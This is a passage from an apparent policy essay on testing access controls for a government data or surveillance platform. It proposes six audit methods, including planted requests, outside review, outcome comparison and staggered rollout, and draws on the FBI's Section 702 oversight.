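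The flagging method could be useful elsewhere. Each time an employee opens a patient's record, hospital software can look for an appointment, a prescription or a ward assignment that links the employee to the patient. If it found such a link for 95% of a million openings, reviewers would have 50,000 left to examine. The method's value would then depend on how many of the 50,000 were proper and how many of the other 950,000 were improper. For example, a nurse assigned to a neighbour's ward would be linked to the neighbour but might still open the record out of curiosity.

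### A test programme for one platform

No agency seems to have tested its controls against all four claims. The invented agency could do it with six tests, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

| Test | Result that would count against the control | Who would have to grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Planted improper requests | The platform permits them, or reviewers don't notice them | The agency, for test accounts; the supplier, for fictitious records |
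| Random review by outsiders | More improper searches than a limit set in advance | The agency, for the log and the case files; the court, for sealed orders |
| Comparison with arrests or cases opened | Arrests at addresses that nobody looked up on the platform | The agency's field offices and the courts |
| Checks for a shift to other tools | Searches elsewhere rise as searches on the platform fall | Partner agencies and other suppliers |
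| A record of every override | Overrides cluster around one operation or one senior official | The supplier, to build the record; the agency, to release it |
| Staggered introduction across offices | Offices with the control improve no more than those still waiting | The agency's leaders, for the timetable; the supplier, to switch it on office by office |

For the planted requests, an inspector adds fictitious residents to the data, some with a removal order in force, some with a cancelled order and some with none. Testers then search for these residents from ordinary accounts. They also make lawful requests to see whether the platform refuses any. If the platform permits none of 300 improper requests, the inspector can say that fewer than about 1% of requests like these would get through.

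Planted violations can also show how many real ones reviewers miss, which helps the agency interpret a low count. Suppose testers run 50 searches with plausible but false reasons, which the platform cannot block, and the agency's reviewers catch 20, or 40%. If the same reviewers found 12 real violations that quarter, the true number was probably nearer 30, assuming the planted cases are about as hard to spot as real ones.

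The inspector could test the agency's leaders as well as its officers by having an administrator add "OR person on list D" to the address rule, where list D contains only fictitious people. The control would pass if the platform rejected the change or alerted the court the same day. Ordinary security testers would never try this, because the agency hires them.

Outside reviewers should sample searches from the database's record of released addresses as well as from the platform's log. Sampling only from the log would have missed every use of the FBI's filter. Reviewers should also judge some of the same searches independently. If two careful reviewers often disagree about what is proper, the rule may be at fault, and a compliance rate based on it won't mean much.

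Comparing the platform's log with outcomes helps to identify information that officers obtained outside the platform. If officers make 1,000 arrests at home addresses in a quarter and the log contains a search for 940 of them, someone should ask where the other 60 addresses came from. Some will have come from tips. What the comparison shows also depends on which outcomes are counted. ODNI reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no investigations of Americans based on Section 702 data, apart from those it classed as concerning national security. That is reassuring about ordinary crime, but it excludes the investigations in which the FBI would be most likely to use the data.

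A control can look more effective than it is if users switch to other tools. If searches on the platform fell by 4,000 a month while the agency's requests to a partner rose by 3,000, most of the drop would be searches that had moved to the partner. The agency may not know about these requests. When GAO asked federal agencies which face-search systems their employees used, it found that some did not know.

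The override record should include refusals, emergency exceptions and changes to the rules, along with what happened after each. The FBI records the sensitive searches that its deputy director approves but not the ones the deputy director rejects. A witness told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that there had been "two or three" refusals, but the FBI could not provide any examples. Without a record of refusals, nobody can tell whether the approver exercises judgement or approves every request, or whether someone resubmitted a rejected request the next day with a more persuasive justification.

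Staggered introduction is the only one of the six that can show that the control caused an improvement. Suppose the agency has twenty offices and draws lots to decide which ten get a new justification prompt in January and which ten wait until July. Outsiders who don't know which offices have the prompt review a sample of searches from each:

| Improper searches | Before January | January to June | Change |
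|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the prompt | 2.0% | 0.8% | −1.2 points |
| Offices still waiting | 2.0% | 1.6% | −0.4 points |

The waiting offices improved too, perhaps because everyone had heard about the review. The prompt's effect is the difference between the two changes, 0.8 points. An agency that looked only at the first row would have credited the prompt with 1.2 points. The reviewers should also count lawful searches in both groups, to see whether the prompt discouraged those. The agency can't use this method for a control that the law already requires everywhere, but it can use it for an extra control or when a new statute allows time to comply.

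The FBI missed a chance to learn something similar. Since June 2023, at least one of its field offices has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told the watchdog that the extra work was manageable. The FBI could have compared that office's errors with those of similar offices with little effort, although an office that volunteers for stricter rules may be more careful to begin with.

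Nearly all of this evidence would require the agency under test to give outsiders access, and it has little reason to do so unless someone can compel it. The watchdog reviewed the FBI's searches because Congress ordered it to. The Justice Department lawyers who audit those searches cannot access the FBI's systems directly and work from logs that the FBI sends them. The FBI's own audit office had six people on its national security team and more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 it lost its status as a separate office. The law that required the lawyers to audit every search for an American set that requirement to expire on 20 April 2026.
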